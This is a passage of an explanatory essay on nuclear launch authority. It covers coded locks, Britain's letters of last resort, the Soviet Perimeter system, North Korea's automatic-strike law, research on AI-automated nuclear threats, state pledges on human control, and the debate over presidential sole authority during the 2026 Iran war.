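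The locks protect the weapons only until the codes are sent out. In a crisis, leaders may want to send them early, before an enemy can cut the lines, for the reason Lemnitzer gave. Wiesner presented this option as an advantage, since it would return the forces to "the state of readiness and control that exists today". But that level of control had alarmed the committee in 1960, and the forces would return to it when frightened officers were most likely to misjudge what was happening.

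A lock also does not prevent a bad order from the person entitled to give one, because the codes go out with the message even if the order is unlawful or based on a false warning. Coded locks therefore strengthen the president's sole authority by making it harder for anyone below the president to start a nuclear war.

Permissive action links also make the survival of the leader and the headquarters holding the codes more important. Before 1962, an American officer in Europe could still have fired nuclear weapons after Washington was destroyed, with or without permission.

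## The case for guaranteeing retaliation after the leader's death

If only one person can order retaliation, and only a few headquarters can send the codes, an enemy may hope to escape retaliation by striking them first. Eisenhower dealt with this by letting commanders decide for themselves when they couldn't reach Washington. Alternatively, the leader can decide in advance what should happen, and other people or machines can carry out that decision after the leader's death, with as little discretion as possible.

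Supporters of guaranteed retaliation argue that an attacker has reason to open a war by killing the leader only if doing so makes retaliation less likely. If retaliation would come anyway, the attacker gains nothing and loses the person who could have agreed to stop the war.

Retaliation can't save a country that already lies in ruins after an attack. The surviving officers might see no reason to kill millions more people, and an attacker might count on their restraint. Britain, the Soviet Union and North Korea have each tried to decide beforehand whether to retaliate, but their arrangements leave survivors different amounts of choice.

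### Letters of last resort

Only the prime minister can authorise the launch of British nuclear weapons. In a crisis the prime minister may name deputies to take the decision if he or she is killed, but an attack that destroyed London might kill them too. Britain therefore has "last resort" protocols, which the government first made public in 2008. Gower (2019), who commanded two submarines and later oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, describes them in *United Kingdom*.

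Soon after each prime minister takes office, Cabinet Office staff explain the options, and the prime minister then writes a letter to the commanding officer of each of the four missile submarines. Only the serving prime minister knows what the letters contain. Forces News reports that they are handwritten and identical, and that each is kept in a safe inside another safe.

The government has never published the options. Forces News lists four:

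- retaliate;
- do not retaliate;
- use your own judgement;
- put the submarine under American or Australian command, if possible.

*The Guardian* printed a similar list in 2016. In *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, Pashby reports asking the Ministry of Defence in July 2026 for documents that would confirm the list. The ministry replied that it had none. It also said that nobody keeps the old letters once new ones replace them, so historians may never learn what any prime minister chose.

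According to Gower, a commander on patrol who thinks that a devastating strike may have occurred must complete a long, exhaustive process with many stages before opening the safe. The stages are secret. The best-known supposed test is whether the submarine can still pick up BBC Radio 4 on long wave, which the blog Naval Gazing (2026) calls the most curious of the reported signs. The commander can take this time because an enemy is very unlikely to find the submarine, so its missiles will still be available a week later.

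Under Gower's argument, the letters deter whatever they contain, because an adversary can't rule out that the prime minister has ordered retaliation. A prime minister who thinks revenge is pointless can therefore write "do not retaliate" without weakening deterrence, as long as nobody finds out. So Britain guarantees only that its commanders will have an instruction, which may not be an order to strike.

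The letters also give the commander more discretion than they seem to. The commander judges whether Britain still has a government, and a letter with the third option would leave the whole decision to the commander, with fewer written conditions than Eisenhower set. Gower adds that the last-resort policy is why British missiles have no coded locks. The instructions may also come from a prime minister who has left office. When Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer in 2026, the submarine on patrol was presumably still carrying Starmer's letter.

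### Perimeter

The Soviet Union kept most of its missiles on land, where an enemy could find them. By the 1980s American submarines were getting missiles accurate enough to destroy command bunkers. The submarines could fire from close to the coast, leaving Soviet leaders only minutes to react. Soviet engineers had begun work in 1974 on a backup command system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand". It entered service in January 1985.

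Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, explained how it was supposed to work:

1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis. The rest of the time it is dormant.
2. Sensors that measure ground tremors, radiation and air pressure look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they find any, the system checks its communication links with the General Staff, the military high command. If the links still work and some time passes without further signs of attack (probably between 15 minutes and an hour), the system shuts down, because leaders who could order a counterattack are presumably alive.
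4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes directly to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

The officers can then fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets fly across the country, they broadcast launch orders to the remaining nuclear forces.

Other insiders disagreed about whether the process still involved people. Colonel General Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in 1992 that once someone activated the system, it would launch all the missiles automatically. That same year, Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, said that the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party adviser on arms policy, said in 1993 that the system was working by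 the early 1980s but needed someone to turn it on. Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a missile research institute, gave an account that conflicts with Korobushin's. He said that engineers had designed an automatic version but Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev turned it down on Korobushin's advice.

Most later accounts include a human crew. In 1993 Bruce Blair described missiles that could fire automatically, but by 2007 he was calling the system "semi-automatic". Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also says it needs human action before a launch. The journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker, and says that Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic machine but decided it was crazy.

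The witnesses were most likely describing two designs, an automatic one that the leadership rejected and a crewed one that it built. "Automatic" may also have referred to the last step, if the command rockets could launch missiles without any action by the missiles' own crews.

Nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom the officers in the bunker have. If they decide whether to launch, as Hoffman says, Perimeter is a form of pre-delegation to three officers far more junior than Eisenhower's commanders, although the sensors limit when they receive that authority.

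Yarynich also said that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who receives an unconfirmed warning may feel forced to launch at once, before the incoming missiles land and make retaliation impossible. With Perimeter, the leader could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning was true. The secrecy around the system fits this explanation, because a system built mainly to frighten the Americans would have been more useful if the Soviet government had announced it. Former officials began to describe it to American interviewers only in the early 1990s.

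The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. In 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" during a public quarrel with Donald Trump. Trump replied that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea, by contrast, set out its arrangement in a published law. The Supreme People's Assembly passed it unanimously in September 2022, according to *DPRK’s Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* from IFANS, a South Korean research institute. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces. But if an attack by hostile forces puts the command system "in danger", "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", according to the state news agency's wording, quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through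 in new N Korea nuclear*. The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance". Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes that North Korea had not stated such a rule before.

Ankit Panda, an expert on North Korea's nuclear forces, told reporters that the word "automatically" may mean a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim were killed, so it need not mean that a machine would launch the missiles.

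North Korea's law sets a much looser trigger than Perimeter's. Soviet sensors had to find signs of a nuclear explosion and a break in communications, but the North Korean law could apply while Kim was alive and in contact, and before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. It also permits nuclear use when an attack on the nuclear command is "imminent", according to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*. A conventional air raid, or a military exercise that looked like preparation for one, might meet these conditions. Analysts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* warned that giving lower commanders launch authority in a crisis could make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely.

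North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026 and put the full text online in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*; Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). In the 2023 version, the article making Kim supreme commander of the armed forces did not mention nuclear weapons, whereas the new Article 89 gives him command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate the authority to use them (Institute for the Study of War, *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture*). 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) interprets this as permission to delegate a nuclear counterstrike in a crisis.

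Some newspapers treated the automatic strike itself as new. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, from May 2026, describes a "revised" law, but the wording it quotes is almost identical to the 2022 wording. It also quotes Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, who thinks American and Israeli attacks on Iran's leaders were the "wake-up call".

A strike "shall" follow automatically under the law, which seems to conflict with the constitution's provision that Kim "may" delegate. The two are consistent if Kim names somebody in advance who would have to launch, which is close to Panda's reading. In that case, North Korea also relies on a person to carry out the dead leader's decision.

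### Would a machine make the threat more convincing?

A few Western writers want to go further than these governments apparently have. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new weapons leave so little time to respond that the United States may need an automated response system based on artificial intelligence. Part of the appeal is that a machine wouldn't hesitate to retaliate after the country had been destroyed.

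*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether people find a nuclear threat more convincing when a computer would carry it out. Its theory comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine similarly gives up the ability to back down, because the machine would launch even though a nuclear war would be irrational.

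The participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In another version, he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft, and kept the final decision to launch for himself. In the automated version, he made the same threat but announced that an AI system would launch the weapon if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

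Everyone read the first version. Members of the public then read one of the other two, and members of Parliament read both in random order. The researchers explicitly told people in the first survey that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, but dropped that line from the later two surveys to make the test harder.

The table compares the automated threat with the nuclear threat that Putin controlled himself.

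| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 British citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 British citizens, February 2024 | 117 British MPs, October 2024 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.56 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower: 20% strongly opposed it, against 10.9% | Lower, but not statistically significant | Support about 9 points lower |
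| Perceived risk that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.61 points higher, not statistically significant |

Making the nuclear threat explicit had a clearer effect than automating it. In the first survey, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon was 35 per cent after the vague warning and 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing Putin's line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent when Putin would decide and 39.1 per cent when the computer would. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, because they made the British public more afraid of it and more willing to spend heavily on defence.

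The MPs thought the computer hardly more likely than Putin to fire, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine, or may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and its sample of 117 people is small.

The study also gave automation an advantage by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to prove this to its enemies. Participants were also judging a threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own country is much easier to believe even without automation, so automating it would probably add less credibility, and the experiment gives little support for doing so.

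### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet Union's partly automated system of warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, then four more. Petrov had only a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors.

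He decided that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack. He later explained that a real American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. He also did not fully trust the system, which was new, and ground radars showed nothing. No missiles arrived. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a warning from Petrov could have led Soviet leaders to order immediate retaliation. The leaders might also have waited for radar confirmation, so it isn't certain that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. But he recognized the error because he expected an American first strike to involve many more than five missiles, which the system did not take into account. A programmer could add a rule to ignore an attack of five missiles, but only after thinking of the problem.

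The case is strong evidence against a machine that launches on warning, like the imaginary Russian system in the experiment, which would have fired on a false detection like this one. It is much weaker evidence against Perimeter, which entered service only in 1985 and waits for explosions. If Yarynich was right, such a system even makes a false warning less dangerous, because leaders have less reason to launch before they are sure an attack is real.

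Perimeter has a different weakness, which is that an accidental nuclear explosion at home, or a single enemy weapon, could look like the end of the Soviet government if a communications link also failed. An explosion near a command centre could itself break the link by cutting the centre's cables. The officers in the bunker would then have authority to launch everything, with nobody above them to say that the war could still stop. Johnson's advisers removed a similar danger from the American instructions in 1968.

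A computer's assessment also depends on the data people give it. The Soviets used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and they gave it mostly data that fitted what they already believed about American aggression. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the program's bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

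Keeping a crew in the system weakens deterrence only slightly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bunker crew would launch after 80 per cent of real attacks and after 10 per cent of false alarms that met the system's tests. Compared with full automation, the crew would prevent nine out of ten mistaken launches, and an attacker would still face an 80 per cent chance of destruction. It is hard to imagine a government that would attack at those odds but not if retaliation were certain.

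### What governments have promised about AI

Most nuclear states now say they will keep people in control of nuclear decisions as they bring artificial intelligence into their forces, but their recent statements promise different things. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements from all nine nuclear states except Israel and North Korea. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes several of them at greater length.

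| Statement | Wording | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the president's order |
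| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision |
| United States, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Informing the president and carrying out the order |
| Russia, May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Not specified |
| France, 2026 | Refers to a 2022 pledge to keep human control of actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions | Critical steps before and after the decision |

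The American, Russian and French statements of 2026 come from national reports for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. France made its 2022 pledge jointly with Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies, if they had not already, stating that AI in their command systems would remain under human control and would never start a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself.

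Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the principle that humans should make any decision to use them. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials from these countries worried the principle might make such a decision seem legitimate. Their objection helped keep a pledge of human control out of an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023.

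### What "human in the loop" leaves open

In 2012 the US Defense Department defined a person as "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action but doesn't have to approve it. Nuclear states have not agreed on either definition. Russia objects even to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. The commander of its missile forces said in 2024 that replacing a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which does not rule out doing so later.

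The Biden-Xi and Indian statements cover only the decision itself. Perimeter with a crew would satisfy them if the officers in the bunker really decide whether to launch. So would a system in which AI did nearly everything except make the decision. The American statement of May 2026 and the French pledge also cover the steps that inform a decision, but they don't specify how much of that work a person must do or check. Su and colleagues describe three main uses for AI in nuclear command: detecting attacks, adjusting targets and supporting decisions with analysis and recommendations. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces told Congress that AI was already "integral" to his command's work of interpreting large streams of data.

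These uses can shape a decision before any person makes it. Kimball describes a president who has little time and receives a menu of strikes that software has drawn up. The president could choose only among those strikes, and would be acting on a warning that the software might also have produced. People under stress also tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias.

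Shortage of time makes this worse. After India fired cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead. A person can approve a computer's conclusion in that time but can hardly check it. AI could give leaders longer to think by spotting an attack earlier, but a government might use the extra minutes to prepare a faster launch instead.

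Nobody can check whether states keep their promises. The Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to implement or enforce the principle. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would need access to some of a state's most secret equipment to learn whether a launch order has to pass through a person, and a software update could change that after they left. A state might also want its enemies to suspect that no person was involved, for the reason Schwartz and Horowitz tested.

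The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". Kimball proposes two more specific rules. States would keep AI warning systems physically disconnected from launch equipment and would not use AI to choose nuclear targets. The first rule would prevent a false alarm from launching a missile directly, but a false alarm could still persuade a president to launch one. Petrov could doubt the satellites partly because he had separate radars to compare them with. An officer whose satellite data, radar data and advice all came through the same software would have much less reason to doubt any of them.

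## The case against letting one person decide

Petrov stood between the warning satellites and the Soviet leaders, so he could stop a false alarm by not passing it on. In the United States, only the officers at the command centre and Strategic Command stand between the president and the launch crews. They can question an order, but they may refuse it only if it is unlawful. Critics of sole authority argue that locks, codes and the two-person rule make it very hard for a captain or a general to start a nuclear war, but do nothing to stop a president who is mistaken, drunk or ill. They argue that central control shifted the danger from commanders to the president, and that speed made it worse, because the system that keeps everyone else from firing also carries the president's order to the missiles within minutes. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director quoted by Knight-Boyle, said the launch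 system is "designed for speed and decisiveness" and "not designed to debate the decision".

Some of the worry is about the presidents themselves. Knight-Boyle mentions Kennedy's strong pain medication, Nixon's heavy drinking before he resigned, Reagan's Alzheimer's diagnosis five years after he left office, and Trump's flippant remarks about nuclear use. Presidents have also lost the card that proves their identity. When Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in a pocket, and the FBI later found it in a bin. But a president without the card might be unable to order retaliation, which is the opposite of the risk that a president will launch without good reason.

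Bruce Blair, an analyst and former missile launch officer, argued in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that a president could rush commanders into a first strike without good cause, and that commanders could rush a president into retaliating for an attack that wasn't real. Feaver drew a similar distinction for the Senate in 2017, between cases where the military wakes the president and those where the president wakes the military. The two need different remedies, mainly because they allow very different amounts of time.

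### When the military wakes the president

A president woken with news of incoming missiles has a few minutes to decide and can't be sure that the news is true. Greg Weaver, who worked on nuclear plans for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle that officials can be very confident in a warning but that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty". Reagan complained in his memoirs of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

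Mistakes still happen. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and told the whole state that a ballistic missile was coming. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction by text message. The military had detected no missile, so the mistake did not come close to causing a launch. During a war with a nuclear power, though, officials might have wondered whether the enemy had disabled their sensors with a cyber attack. Newer weapons also make warnings harder to interpret. Sensors can't detect whether a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads has a nuclear one, and warning teams can't predict the landing point of a glide vehicle that can change course in flight.

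William Perry, secretary of defence under President Clinton, and Tom Collina, an arms control analyst, argue in *The Button* that American policy puts the president under more pressure than necessary. Russia knows where the silos for America's land-based missiles are, so a president who waits to see whether an attack is real may lose the missiles, but missiles launched on a false alarm can't be called back. Perry and Collina write that this pressure "could force the president into a dangerous corner". They would take the missiles off high alert and end the option of launching on warning. They think deterrence doesn't require an immediate response, and that a president who could rely on submarines to survive an attack would have time to find out what had happened.

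Weaver objects that the Minuteman missile's guidance system, which runs all the time, fairly often fails to restart properly when crews turn it off for maintenance. Weaver also argues that if the United States and Russia both took their missiles off alert, each would race to restore them in a crisis, and whichever finished first would have a reason to strike. Finally, Weaver thinks launching on warning matters only in a massive surprise attack, because in a crisis the president would already have sent more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert.

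The difficulty of restarting the Minuteman is specific to that missile, which the Air Force already plans to replace. The race to re-alert is a more serious problem. But Weaver's point about surprise attacks arguably supports Perry and Collina's case. If launching on warning is useful only when an attack comes without a preceding crisis, it is useful only when a warning is more likely to be a false alarm than a real attack.

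Feaver would instead give the president more time by building missile defences good enough to stop the attack. Nobody has built a defence that could stop a large Russian attack, and an enemy could respond by building more missiles.

Requiring a second official's consent would help little in a false alarm, because a secretary of defence on the same emergency call would see the same false data and have the same few minutes to judge it.

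### When the president wakes the military

Kehler's point that officers would have time to question a president applies when nobody has attacked. Weaver isn't very worried about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day, but sees much less protection against "the president being erratic in a war". The call itself would alarm officers on an ordinary day, but in a war they would already be discussing nuclear options and would have less reason to find an order strange.

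Twice since 1970, senior officials reportedly worried enough about a president to add checks of their own.

The earlier case dates from 1974, near the end of Nixon's presidency. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defence, reportedly told military officials to get approval from him or from Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before acting on a nuclear order from Nixon. Knight-Boyle treats the instruction as fact, but the source is a 2014 *New York Times* obituary of Schlesinger. No written order appears to have surfaced, so nobody can say exactly what he told the officers or whether they would have complied.

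The evidence about General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs under Trump, is much better because Milley testified about his actions. He called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and in January 2021, after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, to assure him that the United States was not planning an attack. He also told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president ordered a nuclear strike. Milley defended these actions before the House Armed Services Committee in September 2021. He said he had been going over the existing procedure with the officers and had not tried to put himself in the chain of command.

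Milley's account is plausible, since the normal procedure brings the chairman into the conference. But the president doesn't have to hold that conference, and by law the chairman advises the president and commands no forces. The officers would not have been obliged to follow Milley's or Schlesinger's instructions if the president told them to go ahead. Even if the officers had called, neither man would have had a clear legal way to stop the order.

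Both supporters and opponents of Trump have objected to this kind of unwritten check. Some Republicans wanted Milley dismissed for what they saw as insubordination. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat who has campaigned against sole authority for years, had objected in 2017 to "trusting the generals to be a check on the President". Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, scholars of security policy and law at Columbia University, argue that nobody can rely on officers to disobey a president without clear legal support, and that such disobedience would be bad for the constitution and for policy. An unwritten check also creates the confusion that defenders of sole authority fear. In 1974, an officer could have received conflicting instructions from Nixon and Schlesinger, with only a private conversation to help him decide which to follow.

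### The duty to refuse

Very few officers could stop a nuclear strike by refusing an unlawful order, though officials often cite the duty to refuse such orders in response to worries about a reckless president. The staff of the command centre and the head of Strategic Command would see the warning data and could ask why the president wanted to attack, but missile crews would see only an authentic message. Feaver told the Senate that people further down presume an order is legal if it reaches them through the chain of command.

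The law also permits more in war than the reassurance suggests. Weaver told Knight-Boyle, for example, that a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians would be proportionate if the president could demonstrate that it would save 170 million Americans. Officers would therefore have to judge a prediction about the course of a nuclear war, possibly within minutes. Government lawyers would almost certainly give advice, but the officers would have to decide whether to obey, and a court could rule only after the missiles had landed.

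A lawful order can also be disastrous. A president who had misread the enemy or lost his temper might order a strike that complied with the laws of war, and an officer would have no legal reason to refuse it. The duty to refuse therefore gives more protection against a president ordering an attack without provocation, which former officials think is the least likely case, than against a bad decision during a war.

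### What reformers would require

Most proposals would put a formal check on first use, so that nobody had to improvise one.

| Proposal | Who would have to agree | Orders covered |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act (H.R. 669 and S. 192), from Senator Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, January 2025 | Congress, by declaring war and expressly authorising the strike | First use |
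| Nuclear First Strike Security Act, from Representative Scott Peters, May 2025 | The secretary of defence, who would certify to Congress that the order was valid and legal | First use |
| Betts and Waxman's plan, 2017 | The secretary of defence, who would certify that the order was valid, and the attorney general, who would certify that it was legal (either could name a substitute) | All orders except during an enemy attack |
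| Two-person control | A second senior official, usually the secretary of defence | All orders |

Representative Ted Lieu's bill would require a vote in Congress before the president could use nuclear weapons first. According to a 2019 Center for Public Integrity report, Lieu argues that using a weapon able to kill millions of people instantly is "an obvious act of war", and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. The objection that a vote would take too long is weak, because the president could still retaliate after a nuclear attack without one.

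The bill faces better objections. Congress has not declared war since 1942, and presidents have fought many wars without a declaration, so in practice the bill would come close to banning first use. Once a war has begun, the president can claim the right as commander-in-chief to choose the weapons. First use is also hard to distinguish from retaliation when an enemy seems about to launch. And the threat of first use is meant partly to deter a conventional attack on allies, who might doubt the threat if Congress had to vote. Brian McKeon, a former senior Pentagon official, answered that "hard cases make bad law" when a senator asked him whether any policy could limit the president without weakening deterrence.

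The strength of the objection about allies depends on whether they need a threat of first use. Without that threat, an enemy considering a conventional invasion would still face American conventional forces, and would risk nuclear retaliation if it used nuclear weapons itself.

Betts and Waxman would have one official certify that the order is valid and another that it is legal. Neither would have to say that the strike was wise. Their proposal makes an exception for enemy attack, when delay would be dangerous, but somebody would have to decide whether an attack was under way, and an argument about that could confuse the chain of command. Knight-Boyle also objects that certification would in practice give unelected officials a veto over an elected president, which may be unconstitutional, though no court has settled the question.

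Critics also doubt that an official whom the president appoints and can dismiss would ever refuse. This objection and the one about an unelected veto weaken each other, because an official who always agrees isn't exercising a veto. If the story about Schlesinger is true, at least one presidential appointee was prepared to refuse. A president could replace such an official with someone more obedient, but that would take time and alert others in the government.

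Requiring a second official's consent to every order is the hardest proposal to put into practice, because it would apply even when missiles were on their way. Suppose the president and the secretary of defence each have a 90 per cent chance of being alive and reachable, independently of each other. The chance of reaching both is 81 per cent, so the risk that nobody could give a valid order nearly doubles, from 10 to 19 per cent. If any one of three such officials could give the second consent, the chance of reaching enough people would rise back to almost 90 per cent. But the president could then ask each of them until one agreed, so adding substitutes also weakens the check.

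Reformers sometimes point to Russia, where three officials reportedly have terminals for handling a nuclear order: the president, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. Published accounts disagree about what the other two terminals do. If a launch needs a code from one of them as well as the president's, Russia has a form of two-person control. If they are spares in case the president dies, they make retaliation more certain and don't restrain the president. Both other officials also owe their positions to the president, so Russia's example does little to answer the question about independence.

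Knight-Boyle reviews most of these proposals and concludes that sole authority "may be the best option" while nuclear weapons exist, and that only eliminating the weapons would remove the danger. That conclusion is convincing for retaliation during an attack but less so for first use, when the president would usually have time to consult.

### The war with Iran

The debate became urgent in 2026. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February, and on 7 April Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran didn't meet his demands. The Arms Control Association's *A Madman Without a Strategy* (2026) left open whether he meant massive conventional bombing or was making a veiled nuclear threat, and condemned the threat in either case. In a statement published by Amnesty International USA the same day, more than 200 organisations and experts called for an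 end to such threats, but the statement was about war crimes generally. The Union of Concerned Scientists asked Congress to outlaw any first use of nuclear weapons. In May, Slovic and McDermott's *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) argued that Trump had many of the psychological characteristics that may lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely.

In June both chambers of Congress voted for the first time for a resolution to end the war in Iran (Murray, 2026, *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran*). In July Trump formally told Congress that military action had restarted after a ceasefire of several months (CBS News, 2026, *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*). In a letter published by Demand Progress (2026), campaign groups accused the administration of escalating the war when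 the law required it to comply with the resolution.

This episode is a bad sign for any plan that relies on Congress, because a president who ignored one vote might ignore another. But the June measure was a concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president for signature and has disputed legal force. An act such as H.R. 669 would give officers a much clearer reason to refuse an order. To become law, though, it would need either the signature of the president it restricts or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override a veto.

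By autumn attention had turned to Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site linked to Iran's nuclear programme. According to Cook's *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like* (2026), its core may lie 100 metres down, where even the largest conventional American bombs would struggle to destroy it. Some people concluded that Trump might use a nuclear weapon instead. Back from the Brink, a campaign against nuclear weapons, and two physicians' groups circulated a statement to Congress. The campaign's *Sign-on letter on Trump’s threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026) describes "multiple, troubling threats" by Trump to use them after the midterm elections. More than 70 organisations had signed by 28 October, and two days later the number had passed 200, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026).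 The signatories warned that even one nuclear weapon "would destroy a taboo that has held since Nagasaki".

On 1 November the broadcaster Tucker Carlson wrote that the administration might be "within days" of a nuclear strike. The post had more than 48 million views by the next day. Cole (2026) pointed out in *Trump threatens to give Iran "the hammer" as Carlson alleges nuclear plot* that Carlson offered no evidence. The White House replied that Carlson had no insight into military planning.

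Trump himself said in a mid-October interview that he would not use a nuclear weapon in the war, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). *How Iran is preparing to deal with nuclear fallout* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that he told Politico on 3 November, "I don't need it". A nuclear strike was probably always very unlikely. But under sole authority the only assurance was Trump's word, and he could have changed his mind without consulting anyone.

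An order for a nuclear strike on Pickaxe Mountain would also have been the kind of wartime order that worries Weaver. The fighting had stopped but no deal had ended the war, the target was military, and a planner could argue that no conventional weapon would work. Officers might have thought the strike reckless but been unable to say with confidence that it was illegal.

Although Trump's party lost control of Congress in the November elections, Eyal (2026) judged in *With US Congress flipped, Trump faces hard choices on the Iran war* that Trump had "never been freer to bomb Iran".

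### What Americans think

In a 2023 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61 per cent of Americans said they were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president having sole authority over nuclear launch decisions. Support for sole authority can also change quickly in a crisis. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* describes a June 2025 survey in which the share of Americans with military training who wanted the president to keep sole authority fell by 10 percentage points as the United States bombed Iran.

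More recent polls have asked about Trump instead of the arrangement. AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump’s decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of Democrats, 65 per cent of independents and 20 per cent of Republicans had little or no trust in him to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons. That poll ran from 19 to 23 February, just before the war. After the war began, 27 per cent of all adults trusted him on this, according to AP-NORC's *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran*.

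The gap between the parties suggests that much of the present concern is about Trump, and some of it may fade under a president Democrats prefer. The 2023 figure is better evidence of unease with sole authority itself, because Joe Biden was president then. But people who are uncomfortable with one person deciding may disagree about who else should have a say.

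## Does central control invite an attack on the leadership?

Giving more people a say over nuclear use would also change what an enemy could gain by killing the president. Supporters of advance authority and of guaranteed retaliation both think that central control makes the leader a target. Their argument has five steps:

1. Only the leader can order the use of nuclear weapons.
2. An enemy that kills the leader, or cuts the leader off before an order goes out, may therefore escape retaliation.
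3. In a crisis this gives the enemy a reason to strike first, because the chance may be gone if it waits.
4. If several commanders can also order retaliation, the enemy has to stop all of them and has much less to gain.
5. Each of those commanders is one more person who might misuse the weapons.

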